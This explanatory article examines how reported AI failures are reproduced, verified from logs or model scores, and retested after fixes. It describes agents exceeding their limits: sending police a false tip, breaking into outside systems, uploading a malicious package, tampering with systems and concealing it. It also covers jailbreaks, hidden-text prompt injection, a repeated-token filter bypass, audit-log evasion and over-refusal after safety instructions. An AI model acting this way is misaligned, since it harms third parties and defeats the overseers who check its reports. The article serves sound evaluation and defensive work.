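Requiring a minimum success rate saves the developer a lot of work. Five attempts are usually enough to see an attack that works half the time, but one that works 1% of the time takes about 300. Testing an agent can involve preparing a web page and a victim's account, then waiting for the agent to finish. If each attempt took five minutes of someone's time, five attempts would take 25 minutes and 300 would take 25 hours, whether the report was true or false.

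The effort a report takes matters because people respond to rewards. At DEF CON, participants needed less than a day to find which paid reports took the least effort, and judges had to spend time on every report. Requiring a flaw to reproduce in 50% of attempts discourages weak reports, including AI-written ones, because the developer can quickly check the claim.

Another reason is that OpenAI wants to pay for fixes. According to ITPro, it won't reward requests for general improvements to a product. An attack that works most of the time often has an identifiable cause, such as a tool that passes on hidden text from a web page, while a failure on 2% of attempts may come from a general weakness in the model that no single patch will remove. But the failure rate is a poor guide to how easily a flaw can be fixed. A rare failure can have a simple cause, such as one faulty server among many, and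 a jailbreak that works every time can be very hard to fix.

### The case against it

A low failure rate can still mean many victims if enough people use the product. On a busy service, the developer could find a one-in-1,000 failure in its logs every day if it knew what to look for, while a reporter could easily make hundreds of attempts without seeing it.

An attacker can also retry a jailbreak until it works. If it works on 5% of attempts, 45 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, and a program can make them in minutes. The developer can partly defend against this by blocking accounts that repeatedly send the same forbidden request.

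That defence doesn't work against text hidden in a web page, which is the kind of attack OpenAI's rule covers. The attacker publishes the text once, and every visit by an agent is a new attempt against a different user. An attack that works 2% of the time would hijack the agents of about 200 users over 10,000 visits. One that works half the time would hijack about 50 over 100 visits. The 50% rule excludes the first attack even though it affects four times as many users.

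Many reports are badly supported, and requiring a minimum failure rate is a crude way to keep them out. A report of 30 failures in 3,000 logged attempts, with the counts for each wording, is far better evidence than a report of one failure in two attempts, even though its failure rate is 1% rather than 50%. Requiring complete logs, checking the sender's earlier reports and paying more for complete reports all discourage weak submissions without excluding rare failures. Rare failures still take a lot of work to reproduce, however, and a small company may not have the staff for it.

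A minimum reproduction rate therefore makes more sense as a condition for a quick reward than as a test of whether to investigate. A developer could pay promptly for failures that its staff can reproduce in a few attempts. For rarer failures, it could ask for more data, with the amount depending on how many people the failure would affect and how badly. OpenAI already allows some discretion, since it may reward flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix.

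### The 50% rule and the shop

If a developer applied OpenAI's limit to the shop's assistant, the result would depend on how the 14 failures were spread across the customer's attempts and how the developer calculated the failure rate. If the developer pooled all her attempts, the rate would be 7%, far below the limit, and her report would fail.

If the failure rate is calculated separately for each wording, the report still falls short if the failures were spread evenly across the wordings. If one wording caused them all, its 70% failure rate passes, although a strict developer could object that the confidence interval for that wording starts at 48%. Testing that wording another 100 times and getting 70 failures would answer the objection, because the interval would then run from 60% to 78%, but the test would reveal up to 70 more orders unless the shop used dummy customers.

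A flaw that meets a programme's standard of proof may do less harm than one that doesn't. Suppose 1,000 customers a day ask about a late parcel. If every wording of the question fails 7% of the time, the assistant gives away about 70 orders a day. If only one wording fails, 70% of the time, and 1% of customers use it, the assistant gives away about seven.

For the attacks in OpenAI's programme, it makes sense to judge a report by the wording that works best, because the attacker chooses the hidden text and will use whichever version succeeds most often. The shop's customers aren't trying to cause a failure, so the average failure rate over the wordings they actually use is a better measure of harm. Even when an attacker hijacks an agent, the victim still chooses what to ask it. An attack might work nine times in ten when the user asks for a summary of the page but hardly ever when the user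 asks for a price, so a reporter should vary the victim's request as well as repeat it.

### How many attempts lay behind the Times's exhibit

The two sides in a lawsuit can't agree to a programme's rules in advance. In the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the parties have argued for nearly three years over how often ChatGPT repeats newspaper articles.

The New York Times's complaint against OpenAI included 100 examples, in Exhibit J, of GPT-4 producing several paragraphs of Times articles, according to OpenAI's reply, reproduced in HackerNoon's *NYT Hired Hackers to Game ChatGPT Into Giving Evidence*. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. It alleged that the Times had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products and had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get these results, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to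 dismiss New York Times suit* (2024).

The Times called the hacking claim false and irrelevant. *New York Times replies to OpenAI's motion to dismiss in testy exchange* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2024) quotes the Times saying it gave GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of its articles. The Times argued that it had to do this because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data.

OpenAI's figure is one side's allegation. If the Times had made 20,000 attempts and the 100 examples were its only successes, the rate would be 0.5%. If it had left other successes out of the exhibit, the rate would be higher. Only the complete record of attempts would show the actual rate. At a September 2024 hearing, reported in Courthouse News' *Newspaper publishers hash out discovery with OpenAI, Microsoft in copyright suit*, OpenAI's lawyer asked for documents on the Times's "failed attempts". He pointed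 to the theory that readers would abandon the newspaper for ChatGPT, which is much less plausible if getting an article takes hundreds of tries. The Times's lawyer replied that the newspaper wouldn't rely on the failed attempts, that the case was about how an average user uses ChatGPT, and that "negative outputs" couldn't disprove copying. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused OpenAI's request.

Each lawyer had a good argument for a different claim. The 100 long passages are strong evidence that OpenAI copied the articles to train its models, no matter how many other attempts failed to reproduce any text. But estimating how much business the Times loses because ChatGPT repeats its articles requires the failure rate, which can't be worked out from the exhibit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked again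 for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit, and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it.

### Twenty million conversations

The parties meanwhile looked for the rate in ordinary use. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), the newspapers and other publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations and later settled for 20 million. The publishers had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would be relevant to their requests. OpenAI objected to handing over millions of private conversations to find so few relevant ones, but Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed.

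OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of word-for-word repetition in the 20 million, a rate of 0.00012%. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words, far shorter than those in the exhibit. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* takes these figures from OpenAI's own brief, in which OpenAI also states that the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated the result in October 2026.

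The 24 cases are consistent with the 100 examples because the two tests used different prompts. The Times had deliberately given the model the openings of articles, while most users in the sample of 20 million were asking about something else. If the publishers' estimate was right, the sample contained between 200 and 1,200 relevant conversations, and 24 cases would be between 2% and 12% of those. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of conversations a month, according to OpenAI's filing, and even at the lowest rate, 24 in 20 million, every 100 million would contain about 120 such cases.

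The sample is so large that chance adds little uncertainty. A count of 24 is consistent with a long-run average of roughly 15 to 36 cases in 20 million conversations. That range assumes that the sample represents all the conversations, which the publishers dispute. In July 2026 they alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations or compressed them into an unsearchable form, and had replaced millions of the conversations they had requested (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the sample. If they are right that the missing conversations differed from the remaining ones, a larger sample of the remaining ones wouldn't correct the error.

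The rate is also harder to establish because OpenAI at some point added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million records from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Conversations from after the filter was added can be used to measure how often the filtered service repeats an article, but not how often the model did so when the Times made its exhibit. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that, as of 11 November 2026, Sidney Stein, the judge in charge of the combined cases, had yet to rule on the two sides' requests to decide the main questions without a trial.

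## Checking a report without making the failure happen again

A developer whose reruns don't reproduce a reported failure can still check the report by looking for a record of the original failure, or by using the model that supposedly produced the reported text to examine it.

### Finding the original exchange

If the shop's customer supplies her conversation number and the shop finds the matching API request, the provider can look up what the model received and what it wrote. If the logged reply contains another customer's order, that proves the failure happened. The log may also show the cause, such as a wrong record from the order tool.

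The log may no longer exist, because providers delete old requests, users delete conversations, and some business customers arrange for the provider to keep no copy of their requests. If the provider keeps every request for 90 days and the report is a week old, a missing entry suggests a wrong identifier, a different route or an invented conversation. But if the customer has a no-retention arrangement, a missing entry isn't evidence for or against the report. Since an existing entry may later be deleted, a developer should copy it on the day the report arrives, before the report joins a queue.

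On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness statement about a real unsolved homicide. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the police knew about it until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. If Anthropic had deleted those logs after 30 days, the only record would have been the police's copy, and the notification email for that copy had gone to spam.

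A large log is hard to search, and a search can only rule out the kind of failure it was designed to find. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had reached the real internet, and reported three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found a fourth incident in August, while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The police tip came to light a few weeks later, but it doesn't contradict that result, because Anthropic considers it much less severe.

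Agents could in principle tamper with their own logs. As of June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contained no case of an agent effectively erasing the evidence. In August, however, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had tampered with company systems and tried to conceal their behaviour (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked*, 2026). Logs are safer when stored where the agent can't write to them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators also have access to system documentation and information about the agent's tools.

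### Scoring the reported text

A developer that has lost the log but kept the weights can test the text itself. It gives the model the original request followed by the reported answer, and the model computes how probable each token was, given everything before it. The model doesn't draw any tokens, so luck plays no part. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities:

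P(answer) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Suppose an answer has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The product is 0.09, so the model would write exactly this answer 9% of the time. The product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. For 200 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, it is about one in 10³¹. The model's ordinary answers are just as improbable, because there are so many ways to write one, so such a low number doesn't prove that the reporter made the answer up.

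The developer can generate 1,000 new answers to the same request with the same model and compare the average of −ln *p* per token for each with that of the reported answer. The 200-token answer averages 0.36, which is unremarkable if most of the new answers average between 0.25 and 0.50. An average of 2 would mean that something in the report is wrong, such as the model version, the wording of the request or the answer itself.

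The new answers must respond to the same request, because some kinds of text are more predictable than others. For example, a list of consecutive numbers scores lower than a list of random numbers, even when the model wrote both (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, *DiFR*, 2025).

A rare failure can have an ordinary average score. If the 200-token answer opens with a token that the model picks once in 1,000 attempts, and the other 199 tokens are as before, the average rises only from 0.36 to 0.39. The developer should therefore check the score of each token to find the unlikely one. But a reporter could produce the same pattern by changing one word of a genuine answer. The evidence is stronger if the software was set to exclude all but the most probable tokens. An answer that contains an excluded token can't have come from that setup, unless the token was close enough to the cutoff for rounding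 to move it across.

Scoring can also reveal a missing instruction. In the case of the Turkish user whose chat contained a racist insult, OpenAI could have scored the insult given only the visible conversation, then again with any custom instructions on the account included. If the instructions turned a very improbable insult into a likely one, they would be the obvious explanation.

The shop's assistant could reveal an order in many wordings, so the probability of one exact answer isn't the failure rate. The exception is a failure that depends on a single token. In the earlier example of a refusal and a compliant answer, the developer could read the 11.9% directly from the model instead of estimating it from hundreds of attempts, but would still have to check that the compliant opening leads to a harmful answer.

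An answer is harder to score when the model writes hidden reasoning first, because the answer depends on that reasoning. If the developer didn't log the reasoning, they can only generate new reasoning several times and score the answer after each attempt, and the scores may differ widely.

### Restarting from just before the failure

The developer can restore the conversation to the point just before the failure and generate many continuations instead of scoring the old text. This method, called resampling, saves a lot of time with agents, since each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

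Resampling estimates how often the failure follows *from that point*, which can be very different from how often it occurs in a new run. Suppose 2% of an agent's runs reach a page with a confusing form, and 80% of those runs then submit it wrongly. The failure rate from the start is 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6%. A hundred new runs would all avoid the failure 20% of the time, while ten continuations from the saved page would all avoid it about once in ten million tries. This makes resampling a very efficient way to confirm that the failure can happen. But a developer who reported that "the agent fails 80% of the time" would overstate the risk to users fiftyfold. To calculate the failure rate for new runs, the developer also needs to know how often runs reach that page, which it may be able to count in its logs.

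Anthropic's incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one incident, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, recognised the company's name and stopped. Anthropic restarted the run from that point many times and let the model take up to ten more actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of these continuations, so it was probably luck that it stopped in the original run.

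Even with that figure, we can't tell how long the attack would have gone on. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. If the same reasoning carried over from one stretch to the next, the model might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

A developer can also edit the saved transcript to test what caused the failure. Anthropic tried different statements at the start of the model's next piece of reasoning. The model always backed off when the statement said the company was real, and never when it said everything was simulated. It backed off 14% of the time after a neutral statement and 5.5% of the time with no edit, so the fair comparison for an edited transcript is one with a neutral edit.

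The restart point also affects the failure rate. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic restarted this run near the harmful actions and added a reminder to stay within the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. Bad behaviour already in the transcript seems to make more of it likely. A late restart can therefore give a high failure rate because the model is continuing what it has already begun, so it makes sense to restart from several points and see where the rate rises.

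The definition of failure affects the results here as much as in any other test. Two experiments started from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. In one, it went ahead on the next turn about 77% of the time. In the other, which covered five turns, it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of continuations. The two experiments presumably counted different things.

### Checking a text against the seed

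If the developer kept the random seed as well as the weights, it can check an answer much more strictly. Many programs that run models add a separate random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each possible token's score and choose the token with the highest total. With the saved seed, the developer can recalculate which token should have been chosen at each position.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and −3.0, and random numbers of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2. At temperature 1, adding each token's score to its random number gives totals of 2.3, 2.2 and −2.8, so the first token should be chosen. If the reported answer has the second token instead, its total is only 0.1 lower, and a rounding difference between two machines might explain that. If it has the third, the gap is 5.1, which rounding almost certainly can't explain.

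Karvonen and colleagues call this method Token-DiFR. It averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with averages from honest runs on different hardware. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in their tests, even though the two calculations were not identical. The check is fast because the model can process a finished text all at once instead of writing it token by token.

They tested the method on three open-weight models, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. For the two smaller models, between 100 and 500 tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed or weights compressed to 4 bits, with few errors. Detecting a slight compression of the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the third model, the main version of the test couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest runs came from several types of GPU, but a version that gave more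 weight to large gaps could. A two-sentence reply about a parcel is too short to reveal such small changes. The tests looked for altered systems and didn't check whether the method can detect a single word edited by a reporter.

Without the seed, a developer can fall back on the average score described above. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this test needs five to ten times as much text to detect some changes, such as compressed weights. This test is also easy to defeat. When they adjusted a compressed model's temperature until its average score matched the original's, the test did little better than guessing.

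Other methods save a small fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as it generates text. TOPLOC, from 2025, records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, and someone with the weights can later recalculate those values and compare them with the record. Karvonen and colleagues say TOPLOC's single fixed threshold misses small changes such as compressed weights. Their version, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999, and needed 25% to 75% less data than existing methods.

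A matching fingerprint shows that the model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A dishonest provider could write any answer it liked, run it through the model and save the resulting fingerprint. Fingerprints that only the provider had stored would therefore not settle a dispute like the one over Pliny's alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.

### Agent incidents that nobody can repeat

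A chatbot's developer can at least send the same request again, but after an agent has changed a website or an account, the original conditions are gone and repeating the action might do more harm. For example, testing how often Claude Haiku 4.5 would write a false tip to the Philadelphia police should not involve sending them another one.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this case and several others, including one where Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) shows how much Anthropic reconstructed from its records. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. The instructions ruled out purchases, logins and destructive submissions, but not filling in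 forms. The model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description of a suspect. The police also had a record of the submission, timed at 11:27 p.m., so the evidence didn't come from Anthropic alone.

Bot Mutiny doesn't mention rerunning the task or how often the accident recurs. The reconstruction can't show whether it happens once in ten runs or once in ten million, which would suggest very different problems. Anthropic could safely estimate part of the answer by giving the model a saved copy of the page and counting how often it tries to submit the form, without letting it send anything.

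The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a rate of unsanctioned actions from the start. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, during a routine test with internet access. One agent had tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, using fake identities to persuade its maintainer, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The attempt failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 35%. eWeek's figure of 10 runs in 122 covers the whole test, which wasn't limited to Mythos 5.

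Anthropic also built a simulation based on its own incidents and AISI's, and ran it from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. This figure doesn't estimate how often the real incidents would recur, because the AI model that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the simulation counted a different set of actions from AISI's test. In every harmful run, Mythos 5 had also correctly described the systems or the people it met as fake.

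Investigators can't tell from complete logs why a model acted as it did. In July Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational mistakes, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the PyPI run, one piece at a time, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly identified such evidence as real only 1% of the time. Anthropic now says that it relied too heavily on the model's own account.

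OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI and two outside firms published technical accounts in August, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic tested whether eight of its released models would carry out a simplified version of the attack, and none did. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried it out in 38% of runs. These results are evidence about how such behaviour can arise, but they don't show how often OpenAI's agents would do the same, because those agents are different models.

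The best record of a failure is sometimes on a third party's website. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes outside researchers' documentation of more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had reportedly made to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI had known about the incident and chosen not to disclose it. The researchers could count the edits but not the runs in which the agents had left the wiki alone, a number only OpenAI could provide.

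### What outsiders can check

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, calculate how likely it is to give a reported answer, and restart the conversation from any point. They can keep the weights and check the report years later. If the failure occurred on a hosted copy, they also need the host's hidden instructions and settings, or a genuine answer may look improbable.

An outsider can also test the host with a Token-DiFR check at temperature zero, which needs no seed. This would catch an honest mistake, but a dishonest host could evade it by running the proper model only for requests at temperature zero.

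With a closed model, an outsider can often resend the saved turns through the API and count how often the failure follows. They can't score the old answer or check it against a seed, because both need the weights. Anthropic published the full transcript of the PyPI incident, but Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Most readers can therefore try the transcript on other models but not on Mythos 5.

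Independent investigators can sometimes learn more. Anthropic has agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks. The first search missed a set of relevant records, which shows that METR still depends on Anthropic to find and hand them over.

Checks that need the original model are impossible if the developer has deleted it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Reports can also concern versions that the public never used. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic put new questions to that version after discovering the incident in August, so it must have kept those weights too.

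To repeat the shop customer's conversation after the model is retired, the developer would need the old filters and serving software as well as the stored weights, and the shop would need its old instructions and the order tool's original result. Unless the provider signed a record identifying the system at the time of the conversation, the customer would have to trust that both companies had put the right pieces back together.

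## Showing that a flaw has been fixed

Suppose the shop tells its customer that it has repaired the assistant. After the change, its staff asked her question 20 times and never saw another person's order. If the assistant still failed 7% of the time, there would be a 23% chance of seeing no failures in 20 attempts, so the repair may have done nothing.

In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard told journalists about a prompt that made Grok produce sexual and violent images. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused (Axios, *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). Mindgard had a video of the prompt working that same weekend, and said repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

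### How many attempts a retest needs

The shop should first decide what failure rate would be unacceptable. By the rule of three, 200 clean attempts put the rate below about 1.5%. If 1,000 customers a day ask about a late parcel, the assistant could still give away up to 15 orders a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, or fewer than one order a day, the shop needs 2,995 clean attempts.

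A fix outside the model would be easier to prove. If the order tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders, the assistant never receives anyone else's and so can't reveal them. An engineer can check what the tool returns with an ordinary software test.

Some flaws have no such repair, and a good fix may leave a small failure rate. Suppose that 1% is unacceptable and the repaired model fails 0.2% of the time. A test that allows no failures will reject this model nearly half the time. Allowing one or two failures makes the test fairer but longer:

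| Failures allowed | Attempts needed to rule out 1% | Chance that a model with a 0.2% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

The developer has to choose a row before testing. If it plans 299 attempts but extends the test to 473 after seeing a failure, a bad fix is more likely to pass.

A retest can also come out clean because the test no longer works. For example, the shop's test account might have no late parcel. If the developer kept the unrepaired version, running the same test on it should bring the failures back. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of AI coding agents, replayed five past failures with and without their fixes. It then repeated two of them on older models and on another company's system, with three runs for each combination, to see whether a model upgrade explained why the failures had stopped. Three clean runs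 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, so the comparison could reliably detect only failures that occur in most runs.

### A changed model, a filter or a blocked phrase

A developer can train the model to behave differently, add a filter that screens requests or answers, or block the particular phrase in the report. All three can stop the original request from failing, but other requests usually give different results:

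| Test | Blocked phrase | New filter | Changed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Blocked, often with a fixed message | Blocked, often with a fixed message | Fails less often, with refusals in varying words |
| Fresh wordings | Still fail | Mostly blocked | Mostly improve, by different amounts |
| Other languages, long conversations | Still fail | May get through | May improve less |
| Harmless requests | Blocked if they contain the phrase | Some blocked if the subject is similar | Some refused if the subject is similar |

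These are tendencies, and an outsider can misread them. At DEF CON, for example, OLMo, not the filter, wrote the refusals. The developer can check whether the model itself was repaired by running it with the filter off, and should tell the reporter which kind of repair it made.

The number of new wordings tested matters separately from how often each is repeated. If ten new wordings never fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that no more than 26% of all such wordings are still vulnerable, and repeating the same ten doesn't lower that limit. Lowering it below 5% takes 59 wordings with no failures. Someone who didn't work on the fix should write them, because the engineers may have adjusted the fix to the examples they had.

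*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) shows that a high average refusal rate can hide weaknesses. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of slightly altered harmful requests, yet about a third of the original requests had at least one altered version that got through. More than 20% of the alterations turned a refusal into compliance for some kinds of text, such as ransom notes, but none did for working malware.

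Results for other languages and long conversations should also be kept separate. If the shop spreads 200 clean attempts evenly over the original wording, new wordings, Turkish and long conversations, each group of 50 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. Long conversations matter most when the repair is an added instruction. In Anthropic's reruns of the PyPI incident, a reminder was much less effective once the model had taken three turns after it.

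The shop could also stop every leak by having its assistant refuse all questions about parcels. Testers should therefore also run harmless requests before and after the repair. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tested added instructions meant to protect models from harmful requests and hidden commands. With no added instructions, Claude Haiku complied with none of the harmful requests but obeyed 14.0% of the hidden commands. An early version of the instructions stopped the hidden commands but raised compliance with harmful requests to 5.3%. A later version brought both figures to zero, but the model refused 61.5% of harmless tasks, up from 42.3% with no added instructions.

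Counting those refusals takes care. On 410 answers, *Enmo Safety*'s automatic refusal detector agreed with a model grader only 52.2% of the time.

### Repairs that were too narrow

In January 2026, after worldwide protests about sexualised images of real people, X announced restrictions on Grok. The restrictions blocked such images in Grok's public posts on X. Outside those posts, they blocked the images only in unspecified places where they are illegal. The British regulator Ofcom welcomed the change, and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok.

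Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and each other. It still made sexualized images, even when they warned it that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. Grok's public account had meanwhile stopped producing them in large numbers, so the fix had worked there but not for the route the reporters used.

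Reuters couldn't tell whether the model, the company's policy or chance was responsible for the fall from 82% to 67%. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.15, so chance is a reasonable explanation. Grok refused only some of the 24 requests that didn't produce a sexualised image. It called the request inappropriate in only seven cases, and in others it gave an error message, didn't respond or drew a different person.

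An older case involved a filter that closely followed the published example. In 2023 researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it start printing its training data. In the strongest version of the attack, over 5% of the output was 50-token passages copied word for word. The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November. *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*, their account of the work, warned that blocking repeated words would stop this attack but leave the underlying problem, which is that the model has memorised text and can be made to reveal it.

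404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT had begun flagging such requests, and by early January 2024 OpenAI's API was refusing prompts that repeated a single token many times. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) describe how their team at Dropbox got around this filter. On 8 January, they repeated a string of two tokens 2,048 times, and GPT-3.5 printed more than 100 tokens of a program's online documentation. The next day, a similar prompt made GPT-4 recite part of Genesis, though not on every attempt. They told OpenAI on 24 January, and by 29 January the filter also blocked repeated strings of several tokens.

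Whether the attack still worked also depended on which service ran the model. After the researchers published, a journalist found that GPT-3.5 still produced random text on Microsoft's Azure service but not on OpenAI's own API, according to The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, later surveyed AI products and found that one was still vulnerable to repeated tokens, though most were not.

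Software flaws are sometimes fixed incompletely too, but public records link the remaining flaw to the original. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) gives an example from PyYAML, a Python library. After its developers fixed one flaw only partly, the remaining flaw got its own CVE number and an entry that named the first. Developers of language models could link their reports in the same way, so that whoever tests the next fix can start with every wording that got past the last one.

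### A workaround that hid a deeper bug

Engineers can also undo a fix by accident. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped a token at temperature zero. On 26 August 2025 it removed the workaround while rewriting that part of the software, because its engineers believed they had fixed the cause. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. A fast, approximate way of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

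This bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic withdrew the change from Claude Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not reproduced the bug on that model, and later replaced the approximate method with an exact one. A developer who has a plausible cause and an easy fix can apply the fix without first reproducing the flaw.

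### When the failure vanishes before review

Microsoft 365 Copilot normally adds an entry to a company's audit log when it summarises a file for an employee. In July 2025 a researcher at the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot added no entry if the employee asked it not to link to the file. Sometimes the entry was also missing by chance.

The researcher reported this on 4 July, and on 7 July Microsoft marked the report "reproducing". When the researcher tried to add evidence on 10 July, Copilot already behaved differently. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes the worry that Microsoft would now claim it couldn't reproduce the fault. Microsoft accepted the report and scheduled a full fix for 17 August. But it assigned no CVE number, saying customers had nothing to install, and told the researcher it had no plans to disclose the problem.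 The fix couldn't restore the missing entries, so some companies may still be relying on incomplete logs.

If Microsoft had rejected the report, the researcher's dated records would have been the main evidence. Such records are weak evidence of a change if they contain only one failure followed by one clean attempt. But if the shop's customer has 14 failures in 200 attempts from one week and none in 200 from the next, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.0001. That is strong evidence of a change if the failure rate is otherwise fairly steady from day to day.

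It also helps to give the company a record early. Microsoft asks people who find a flaw in 365 Copilot to click the thumbs-down button and enter "MSRC report" with the conversation ID. This points Microsoft to its own record of the conversation, which a later update won't change.

A company's own records can support a report that nobody can reproduce. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes receiving what looked like another person's medical data during ordinary use of ChatGPT. Reviewers closed the report as "Not reproducible". After a wider internal review, they reopened it, confirmed a technical fault that "occurred only in narrow conditions", and paid $2,000. OpenAI didn't confirm that the data was real, although parts of Uzonyi's account imply that it did. Uzonyi recommends that someone with access to the logs check any report of leaked personal data before closing it, and the shop's customer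 has good reason to ask for the same.

### Whether the date of submission should decide credit

Microsoft requires that a flaw be reproducible on the latest version. This makes sense for installed software, because it stops people from reporting flaws that an available update already fixes. But on a hosted service, the company's own update can disqualify a finding that was correct when the company received it.

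When two people report the same fault, Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated on 20 November 2026, give the reward to the first eligible submission, though a later report with new information may earn something too. A reporter who disputes a decision can ask for one re-review within 30 days. Microsoft may pay extra if the reporter supplies a working exploit within 90 days of the original report, but the reporter may be unable to build one if the service changes in that time.

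Relying on the submission date alone could credit the wrong party. Someone could invent a transcript of a failure that nobody can now test, or the developer may have found the flaw first and been about to repair it. A log entry can confirm the failure, and an internal ticket can show when the developer knew about it. Credit should depend on the submission date if a log or a saved version of the model confirms the report. If neither exists, the developer could mark the report as unconfirmed and review it when a similar one arrives.

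Under such a rule, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity might get first credit for the Copilot flaw. Pistachio's researcher learned afterwards that Bargury had found and disclosed it a year earlier.

### Testing old flaws after every update

In regression testing, developers of ordinary software keep a test for each fault they have fixed and rerun all the tests after a change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of important cases, including failures already observed, whenever the model, prompts, document search or documents change substantially. The shop should also run its tests on a schedule to catch unannounced updates.

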